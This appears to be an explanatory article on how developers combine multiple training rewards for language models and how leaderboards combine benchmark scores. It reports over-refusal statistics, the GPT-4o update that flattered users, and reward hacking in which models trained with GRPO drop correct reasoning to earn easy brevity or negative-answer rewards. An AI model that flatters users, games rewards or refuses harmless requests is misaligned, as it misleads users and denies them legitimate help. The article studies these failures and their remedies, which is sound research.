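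Wang and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model. Training with it produced more answers that beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness than training with the best of nine weighted sums did. This test favors their method, which was designed to produce answers that are good on both. When they trained for harmlessness alone, the transformation also made the model less likely to tell users to consult a doctor or lawyer.

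Meta used a threshold for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the reward before rescaling and the penalty for drift was

R = r_safe, if the prompt was tagged as risky or r_safe was below 0.15
R = r_help, otherwise

with both scores between 0 and 1. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for a safety score below 0.15. In Meta's safety tests, 89% of the answers that the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers. The remaining 45% would be rewarded purely for helpfulness if their prompts had no tag. On tagged prompts, helpfulness has no weight at all, so a blunt refusal can get the highest reward.

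OpenAI multiplies the two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

R = h·s

Other methods, such as Safe RLHF, set a limit on harm instead of combining it with helpfulness in one score.

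The table applies these formulas to three invented answers to a question about a hazardous chemical. To make the formulas comparable, it uses the same numbers both as grades and as probabilities of beating the reference. The highest reward in each row is in bold.

| Formula | Careful answer (help 0.9, safety 0.9) | Dangerous answer (help 0.999, safety 0.1) | Bare refusal (help 0.05, safety 0.99) |
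|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 2.20 | **2.35** | 0.83 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | **−0.21** | −2.30 | −3.01 |
| Llama 2, prompt not tagged | **0.90** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2, prompt tagged | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.99** |
| Product | **0.81** | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum favors the dangerous answer because log-odds have no upper limit. Reducing the weight on helpfulness to 0.48 would put the careful answer first, but a dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 0.9999 would then win. The table shows that the other formulas also wrongly rank the dangerous answer above the bare refusal, because the refusal is so unhelpful. The only exception is Meta's rule when the prompt is tagged.

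OpenAI addresses this by changing what counts as helpful. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score, h, by completing the task or by helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. If such a refusal scores 0.5, its reward rises to about 0.5, compared with 0.10 for the dangerous answer.

Multiplying the two scores still lets helpfulness make up for some harm. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.4. Helpfulness can't raise the reward only when the safety score is zero, which OpenAI gives for severe or definite violations.

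### What changed when OpenAI stopped rewarding plain refusals

OpenAI had previously trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model supplied the calculations when the request used neutral technical language, but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the wording was neutral, but pointed the user to safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

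A controlled comparison used two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and a new version trained differently. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, rated 90% of the new version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%.

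In a separate evaluation with automated graders, helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts. Part of this gain comes from the grading scale, which gave a plain refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. The new version was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly less severe.

These results come from OpenAI's own tests, which compare two complete approaches to safety training. The new approach changed both the example answers and the reward, so the results do not show that multiplying the scores works better than another formula. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing body of research similarly trains models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of just refusing.

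### Measuring over-refusal and harmful compliance

A model can fail by refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) or by complying with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both failures in 21 openly available models. The table shows results for five of them on OR-Bench, a set of prompts including many harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
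|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Developers can still face a trade-off, because some models are better than others at recognizing harmful requests, and these differences can hide it in the correlation. Qwen did better than Llama and Airavata on both measures, so the developers of Llama and Airavata could in principle have improved one rate without worsening the other. The trade-off appears among DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon, the three models that no other model beats on both measures. Qwen's over-refusal rate is about half a percentage point higher than DeepSeek's, but its harmful compliance rate is nearly 30 points lower. Falcon's over-refusal rate is almost 9 points higher than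 Qwen's, and its harmful compliance rate is only 0.16 points lower.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between topics. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts on a benchmark about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas found that harmful compliance rates depended considerably on which language model judged the answers, while refusal rates were stable across judges. They tested mostly small, older models.

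In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on protein-design tasks. Each task came in three versions that differed only in how dangerous the target protein or its source was. Overall refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

The researchers argue that refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. They prefer Youden's J, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than that of earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts.

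Youden's J is more informative than a refusal rate, but it is also a composite, giving equal weight to the share of risky prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. A model that refuses 90% of risky prompts and 20% of harmless ones gets 0.7, the same as a model that refuses 70% of risky prompts and no harmless ones. Someone worried about biological weapons might strongly prefer the first model, and a biologist the second.

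Weidener and colleagues at Applied Scientific Intelligence also found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same stated reason. They think these refusals depend more on how Anthropic provides access to its models than on the models themselves. If so, a better combination of training rewards would do little to reduce the refusals.

### How separate improvements made GPT-4o flatter its users

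The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a new reward can upset the balance between existing ones. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then combines them in one update. This one included a new reward based on user ratings, more recent data, and changes to how the model used memory.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together, even when the rewards are just added. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, and two new rewards each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher.

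| Weight on main reward | Weight on each new reward | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2, one new reward | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.2, both new rewards | 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.12 |

The candid answer wins when the developer tests either new reward alone but loses when both are present. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not said what weights it used. Its post also did not report how much each change contributed, and some of the changes were not rewards. The weighting was probably not the only problem, since OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

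Most of OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. A small group of users also seemed to like the new model in a trial. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so they were likely to have the same bias. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

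The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The company said it would add tests for flattery and would block future releases over problems with a model's behavior, even if user trials looked good.

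## How an easy auxiliary reward can displace the main one

Since the GPT-4o update, researchers have studied simpler combinations of rewards by training a small language model on a main reward, such as whether a math answer is correct, and one auxiliary reward, such as whether the answer is short. In some of these experiments, the model learned to earn the auxiliary reward and nearly stopped solving problems, even though a developer could reasonably want both correctness and brevity.

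### How GRPO scores a group of answers

GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt by giving each answer i an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / SD(r)

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model answers a math problem four times, and each answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being short.

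| Answer | Correct | Short | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage if each reward is normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The sums have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so an answer with a sum of 1 has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43 = 0.58. Only A is correct, but B and C get the same advantage for being short, even though they are wrong. Since there are two of them, this group pushes the model towards short, wrong answers twice as strongly as towards correct ones.

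GRPO also discards the size of the gap between answers when their total rewards take only two values. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers, one of which earns nothing. The other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because GRPO divides the gap by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to it.

A reward with a wide numerical range can dominate the sum. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three rewards, in which the variance of the third reward makes up 91.1% of the variance of the total. Its effective weight is about 93%, so the advantages mostly reflect that reward. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real training. They rewarded a model for giving answers that agreed with its other answers and for being confident in its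 wording. When they added the two rewards before normalizing, confidence influenced the updates about ten times as strongly as agreement.

### Normalizing each reward separately

One remedy is to standardize each reward within the group before adding them:

A_i = (r_i1 − mean(r₁)) / SD(r₁) + … + (r_iK − mean(r_K)) / SD(r_K)

*MO-GRPO* (2025) and GDPO both use this formula. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

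In the example, A now gets 1.73 for being correct and −1 for being long, a total of 0.73. B and C each get −0.58 for being wrong and 1 for being short, a total of 0.42. A has the highest advantage because correct answers are rarer in this group than short ones. But B and C have a combined advantage of 0.85, so the push towards short, wrong answers is still slightly stronger than the push towards the correct one.

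Separate normalization improved results. *MO-GRPO* reports better performance than GRPO on translating English into Japanese and Chinese and on following instructions. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, rewarding correct calls and correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they instead removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3% and no answers were correctly formatted.

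They also trained three models on math, with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The table shows the models' accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
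| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but all three models were less accurate on AIME after training than before. Some loss is to be expected when a model has to reason more briefly, though accuracy often rose on the easier benchmarks. With both methods, the smallest model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, but under GRPO it started to fall again after about 400 steps.

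### What the correlation correction changes

The variance of a sum depends on how its parts move together, so GRPO makes smaller updates when the rewards are positively correlated. Hu and colleagues wanted to keep this feature without letting a large-scale reward dominate it. CorrGRPO leaves the numerator alone and replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards:

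A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / √(Σ_k Σ_m ρ_km)

Here r_i is the total reward and ρ_km is the correlation between rewards k and m within the group. In the three-reward example, this divides by 2.32 instead of 3.94, so every advantage becomes 1.7 times as large.

The order of the answers and the proportions between their advantages stay the same, and the third reward still has an effective weight of 93%. The paper shows that CorrGRPO changes how much each prompt contributes to training, but not the direction in which that prompt pushes the model. It therefore can't stop an auxiliary reward from outweighing the main one within a group.

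The reported gains are still sizable. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 24.1% of 228 held-out programming problems with CorrGRPO and 15.8% with GRPO. Its average score on four programming benchmarks was 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. On the three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO had almost identical averages, which suggests that the benefit of separate normalization depends on the task. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On one security benchmark, the attack success rate for a 7-billion-parameter model was 6.2% with CorrGRPO and 13.5% with GRPO.

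### A proof that the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that GRPO can train a language model to stop performing the main task even when the main and auxiliary rewards are both valid. They model a single prompt with a primary reward R_P and an auxiliary reward R_A, each 0 or 1. The language model has three possible behaviors.

| Behavior | Chance of earning both | Chance of primary only | Chance of auxiliary only |
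|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | η | 0 | 1 − η |
| Pursue the primary reward | η | (1 − η)·ρ | 0 |

The parameter η measures how compatible the rewards are, and ρ is the chance of succeeding at the main task when the answer doesn't earn both rewards. Pursuing the auxiliary reward always succeeds, but pursuing the primary reward can fail.

A rule f for combining the rewards is symmetric if f(1, 0) = f(0, 1), so that neither reward has priority. Suppose that f is symmetric, that it never falls when a reward rises, and that f(0, 0) < f(0, 1) ≤ f(1, 1). If η and ρ are both below 1, then under GRPO's average update

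P(pursue the auxiliary reward) → 1

as training continues, whatever the starting probabilities, provided none of them is zero. Equal-weight sums meet these conditions. The auxiliary behavior has the higher expected reward, by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)·(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

This is the value of the auxiliary reward multiplied by the chance that the primary behavior earns nothing in a case where the auxiliary behavior would have earned that reward.

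In one example, ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, and the developer's true goal is 0.9·R_P + 0.1·R_A, but the training reward is the plain average of R_P and R_A. Pursuing the primary reward earns R_P with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and R_A with probability 0.1.

| Behavior | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue the primary reward | (0.91 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.505 | 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.83 |
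| Pursue the auxiliary reward | (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 |

In the paper's calculation, pursuing the auxiliary reward earns only 0.045 more training reward than pursuing the primary one, but this makes training converge on a true reward of 0.19 instead of 0.83. The model starts with a 45% chance of pursuing the primary reward and a 5% chance of pursuing the auxiliary one. The primary behavior becomes more common at first, so the true reward rises before it falls.

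Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking if the behavior that maximizes the composite is worse for the true goal than some behavior with a lower composite score. If only the primary reward matters, that is the case whenever ρ is above zero. If the true goal is w_P·R_P + w_A·R_A, with w_P larger than w_A, the condition is

ρ·w_P > w_A

The example easily satisfies the inequality, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is more than 0.1. But if the model succeeded at the main task only 10% of the time, the left side would be 0.09, which is less than 0.1, so giving up on the task would be right by the developer's own standard.

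The theorem describes where training ends but not how long it takes. In the example, GRPO takes about 10,000 steps to make the auxiliary behavior 99% likely, and with other starting points and parameters it can take a million.

### What happened in real training

To test the prediction, Li and colleagues trained several small open models on difficult math problems. The main reward was for a correct answer. In one setting, the auxiliary reward went to any answer shorter than 200 tokens. In another, it went to any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative, so this reward imitated a flaw in a grading program. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B after 500 steps. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

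| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average length in tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian variant | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Separate normalization (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
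| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

The model trained on the equal-weight sum stopped reasoning and only guessed. In an example from an even smaller model, the prompt asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The model trained on the sum replied with just the number 1, while the model trained on correctness alone worked out the right answer, 4. The untrained model's low score is probably partly due to a 512-token limit, which many of its answers must have reached.

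The same thing happened in programming, where the auxiliary reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.350 with the equal-weight sum, 0.593 with correctness alone, and 0.595 with the gate.

During training, the Lagrangian variant raises the weight of the auxiliary reward for brevity while fewer than half of the answers earn it, and lowers the weight once more than half do. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of passing the halfway mark. Training then rewarded only correctness, but the model did not recover. This is weak evidence against constrained training in general, because the constraint set a minimum for brevity rather than for correctness.

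Accuracy did not collapse in every case. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to answer within 128 tokens, the Lagrangian variant kept accuracy above 60%, close to the gate's 63%, though rewarding correctness alone gave 77%. In a model with 30 billion parameters, adding a brevity reward lowered accuracy from 71% to 58%. With the reward for negative answers, that model seemed fine for most of its training, but its accuracy then fell to 4%.

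### Why a small weight can disappear

In the example with the true goal, using the true weights in the training reward would make the primary behavior score higher. But in the table, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did not prevent the collapse with the brevity reward. In the negative-answer setting, the same weights prevented the collapse for Qwen3-4B but not for Qwen3-1.7B, which ended up giving almost 100% negative answers at every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5.

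This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the group of four answers described earlier, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 work as intended. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.72, and the short, wrong answers get −0.48. Now suppose the problem is harder and all four answers are wrong, but two are short.

| Weight on brevity | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
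| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001, 0.001, 0, 0 | 0.0005 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

When the model fails a problem completely, any positive weight on brevity has its full effect, because the weight multiplies both the gap between the rewards and the standard deviation, and so cancels out. In this case, normalizing each reward separately gives the same advantages.

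In Li and colleagues' theoretical analysis of incompatible rewards (η = 0), any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time when it pursues the primary reward. If it succeeds 20% of the time or less, the auxiliary behavior can displace the primary one even with a thousandth of the primary weight, although 85% of the model's initial answers pursue the primary reward. Training data mix easy and hard problems, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

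Without the division, the primary behavior wins whenever w_A / w_P is below ρ. CorrGRPO's denominator would also preserve the weight in the harder example. With a weight of 0.1, the advantages would be 0.05 and −0.05. Li and colleagues did not test CorrGRPO. They tested GRPO without the division only with equal weights, and it also collapsed in that case.

Their figures imply that some of these runs failed in a different way than the theorem describes. After training with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B was correct 20% of the time and always short, which earns 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The model trained on correctness alone was correct 50.3% of the time and short 19.9% of the time, which would earn 0.47 by the same formula. Training therefore did not maximize the weighted reward, so the result is not multi-reward hacking by the paper's definition. With equal weights, however, the collapsed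 model did score higher than the model trained on correctness alone, at 0.60 compared with 0.35.

Training on the minimum rule also failed to maximize the rule's own reward. The rule rewards only answers that are both correct and short, and training on it produced fewer of these (20.5% of answers) than training with the gate did (33.2%). Long, correct answers earn nothing under the rule, so it did little to reinforce correct reasoning until the model's answers were short.

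### The gate and how it chooses an anchor

The gate gives credit for the auxiliary reward only if an answer also earns the main one, which Li and colleagues call the anchor:

M = R_P·(1 + λ·R_A) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. If all four answers are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The paper proves that, in the two-reward model, GRPO with this gate converges on the primary behavior from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as the primary behavior sometimes succeeds on its own.

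On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, the gate lowered pass@4 by about 5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, but made answers 44% shorter. The choice of λ mattered little. Across values from 0.25 to 4, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

To choose the anchor automatically, Li and colleagues train a copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure how far each copy has moved, using the divergence per token

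D = E[ln(π_new(y) / π_old(y))] / E[length of y]

where y is an answer written by the trained copy, and π_new and π_old are the probabilities of that answer under the copy and the original model. The reward with the smallest D becomes the anchor. The idea is that a model usually exploits an easy reward with behavior that the original model almost never produced, such as replying with a bare number, and D is large when the copy does this often. For Qwen3-4B, D was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The method chose correctness in all of the paper's tests.

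However, a small D shows only that a reward reinforces something the model already tends to do. A reward for ending with a full stop would hardly change most models, so that reward might become the anchor. The developers in these experiments already knew that correctness was the main goal, and developers who know their main goal can choose the anchor themselves.

All the auxiliary rewards in these experiments were synthetic, and nobody would deliberately reward negative answers. The brevity and speed rewards are closer to what developers use, but the 200-token limit was severe for a model whose answers averaged 310 tokens when trained on correctness alone. The proofs cover only two binary rewards and one prompt at a time. The gate also requires that one objective clearly come first, so it does not suit a developer who values helpfulness and harmlessness equally.

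### Similar results in other training projects

When Liu and colleagues halved the weight on their length reward, the share of answers over the limit hardly changed. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, a kind of gate other researchers had used before. With GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, the gate raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its 55.4% before training, but also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were over the limit. The gate and separate normalization worked better together than either did alone. Hu and colleagues also used a gate, rewarding programs for speed only if they passed every test.

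*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) trained models to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing. It normalized each reward separately and withheld the writing reward if a caption was much shorter or longer than a reference caption. The 3-billion-parameter model improved on all three of the paper's main benchmarks. A competing model, trained mainly to make captions useful for answering questions, scored higher on the benchmark for that skill, but its captions were three times as long as the original model's and did worse in comparisons of overall quality. Here, combining several rewards prevented the kind of one-sided result that a single reward had produced.

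Joarder and colleagues combined agreement and confidence for similar reasons. Training on either alone eventually reduced a model's accuracy on a set of school math problems to zero. Combining the two, with each normalized separately, delayed the decline, but training still broke down after about 240 steps. The model remained stable for all 340 steps only when the researchers also limited training updates on the 2% of tokens that most reduced the variety of its answers.

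## Averaged benchmark scores and AI leaderboards

When developers release a language model, they publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A table of twenty benchmark scores doesn't show which model is best overall, so several organizations combine them into one score.

### Two current indices

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that runs from 0 to 100. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, and each category has a weight of 25%.

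| Category | Evaluation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (multi-week business projects) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business software) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode (changes to open-source software) | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% |
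| | CritPt (physics problems) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual questions): accuracy | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience: avoiding hallucination | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond (hard questions in many fields) | 10% |

Most of these benchmarks produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which summarizes how often one model's work beats another's. The index converts the rating with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to between 0 and 1, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. When normalization depends on which models are included, adding new models can change older scores. The company prevents this by freezing each model's rating when the model enters the index.

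In some of the evaluations, a single failure can lose a model all credit for a task. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit if the model does something it was supposed to avoid, and GDP.pdf gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. But the index adds the results of the evaluations, so strong knowledge work can offset weak science. For this reason, Raschka (2026) lists category scores beside each total. Mistral Large 4, for example, has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science.

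The research organization Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It sets no weights. Instead, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the ability of model m, which is its ECI score. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

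The approach comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams. If some models have been tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark, their results show how much harder the second one is. Epoch can then compare a model tested only on the first with one tested only on the second. Unlike with an average, adding a harder benchmark doesn't automatically lower every model's score.

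Combining benchmarks into a single score requires assuming that one number describes a model's ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four numbers instead, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The size of a gap between scores also depends on the statistical model, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out, so a rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Epoch has described its work as "just an early attempt" at stitching benchmarks together.

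### What happens when the tests change

Artificial Analysis replaced several parts of its index in September 2026. The table compares scores from the company's *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published on September 2 under version 4.1.1, with those it gave when it announced version 4.3 a few days later.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
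| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

This is mostly a shift of scale. All five models lost 12 to 14 points because the new tests were harder, and their order stayed the same except that Muse Spark, which had tied with Fable 5, fell behind it. By November, version 5 had lowered Muse Spark's score again, to 37, according to its Artificial Analysis page. Anyone who compared that with its earlier score of 62 would think the model had become much worse, though it had not changed. Raschka therefore stores the index version with every score.

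GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the same week, did change rank. Artificial Analysis first found that it performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. That would have given it a score of about 61, below Opus 5. It was 4 points ahead of Sol under version 4.2 and 6 points ahead under version 4.3, which put it above Opus 5 and level with Fable 5.1.

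The component results in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) are enough to calculate where those 6 points came from. The Elo rows below assume that the full scale spans 2,000 Elo points, as it now does for AA-Briefcase.

| Component | Weight in version 4.3 | Astra compared with Sol | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination | 5% | +41 points | +2.1 |
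| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +19 points | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about +90 Elo | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | +9 points | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| Factual accuracy | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 10% | about −45 Elo | −0.2 |

Three of these components, AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA, were new to the index, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 had replaced an easier version. Astra beat Sol on all four. Version 4.3 dropped a test of banking tasks, which hurt Muse Spark. It had just taken first place on that test, and this was the largest single reason for its improved score.

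Neither ranking is wrong, because the newer index measures a somewhat different mixture of abilities, and Astra is better at that mixture. But if a press release said Astra had "caught up" with Fable 5.1, the change would reflect Artificial Analysis's decision to revise the index as well as OpenAI's work.

A change in grading can matter when scores are close. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that check answers to some of its questions. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

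### Saturated benchmarks and faulty tasks

Artificial Analysis replaces tests mainly because models become too capable for them. Epoch's formula shows why a benchmark stops being useful near the top of its range. For example, Epoch estimates that the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Suppose this benchmark makes up 10% of an average.

| Ability of the two models | Expected scores | Difference in the average |
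|---|---|---|
| 143 and 148 | 38% and 63% | 2.6 points |
| 170 and 175 | 99.4% and 99.8% | 0.04 points |

The gap in ability is the same in both rows, but in the second the benchmark adds nearly 10 points to each model's score, so the other components determine their order. The benchmark's effective weight is close to zero, whatever its published weight. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because it was saturated. Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 94% on it.

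Benchmark designers have to trade range against precision when they choose how difficult to make the questions. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, questions of similar difficulty distinguish well between models within a narrow range of ability, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover more models but give noisier results because there are few questions at each level.

Faulty tasks distort scores in a different way. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate for the remaining problems is probably lower, since OpenAI chose the ones most likely to be broken.

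A broken test that fails every model lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. But OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original programmers' solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. The broken problems may therefore reward memorization, adding up to 16 points to the benchmark score of the model that has memorized the most. If the benchmark had a 10% weight in a composite, 16 points would raise the composite score by 1.6, nearly as much as the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in version 4.3.

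A faulty test can also favor one style of work over another. Until September, Artificial Analysis failed correct programs on SciCode, one of the tests in its index, if they took more than 60 seconds to run. The company then raised the limit to 300 seconds. Readers could not have told from the composite score that some models had been losing points for slow programs.

### How a third model can reverse two others

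Some leaderboards avoid the problem of scale by counting wins, regardless of margin. The mean win rate, which Stanford University's HELM leaderboard adopted in 2022, is the share of other models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over all benchmarks.

Suppose that models A and B take five benchmarks, and that model C then joins them.

| Model | Benchmarks 1–3 (score on each) | Benchmarks 4–5 (score on each) | Mean win rate without C | Mean win rate with C | Mean score |
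|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 66 |
| C | 50 | 50 | – | 0.20 | 50 |

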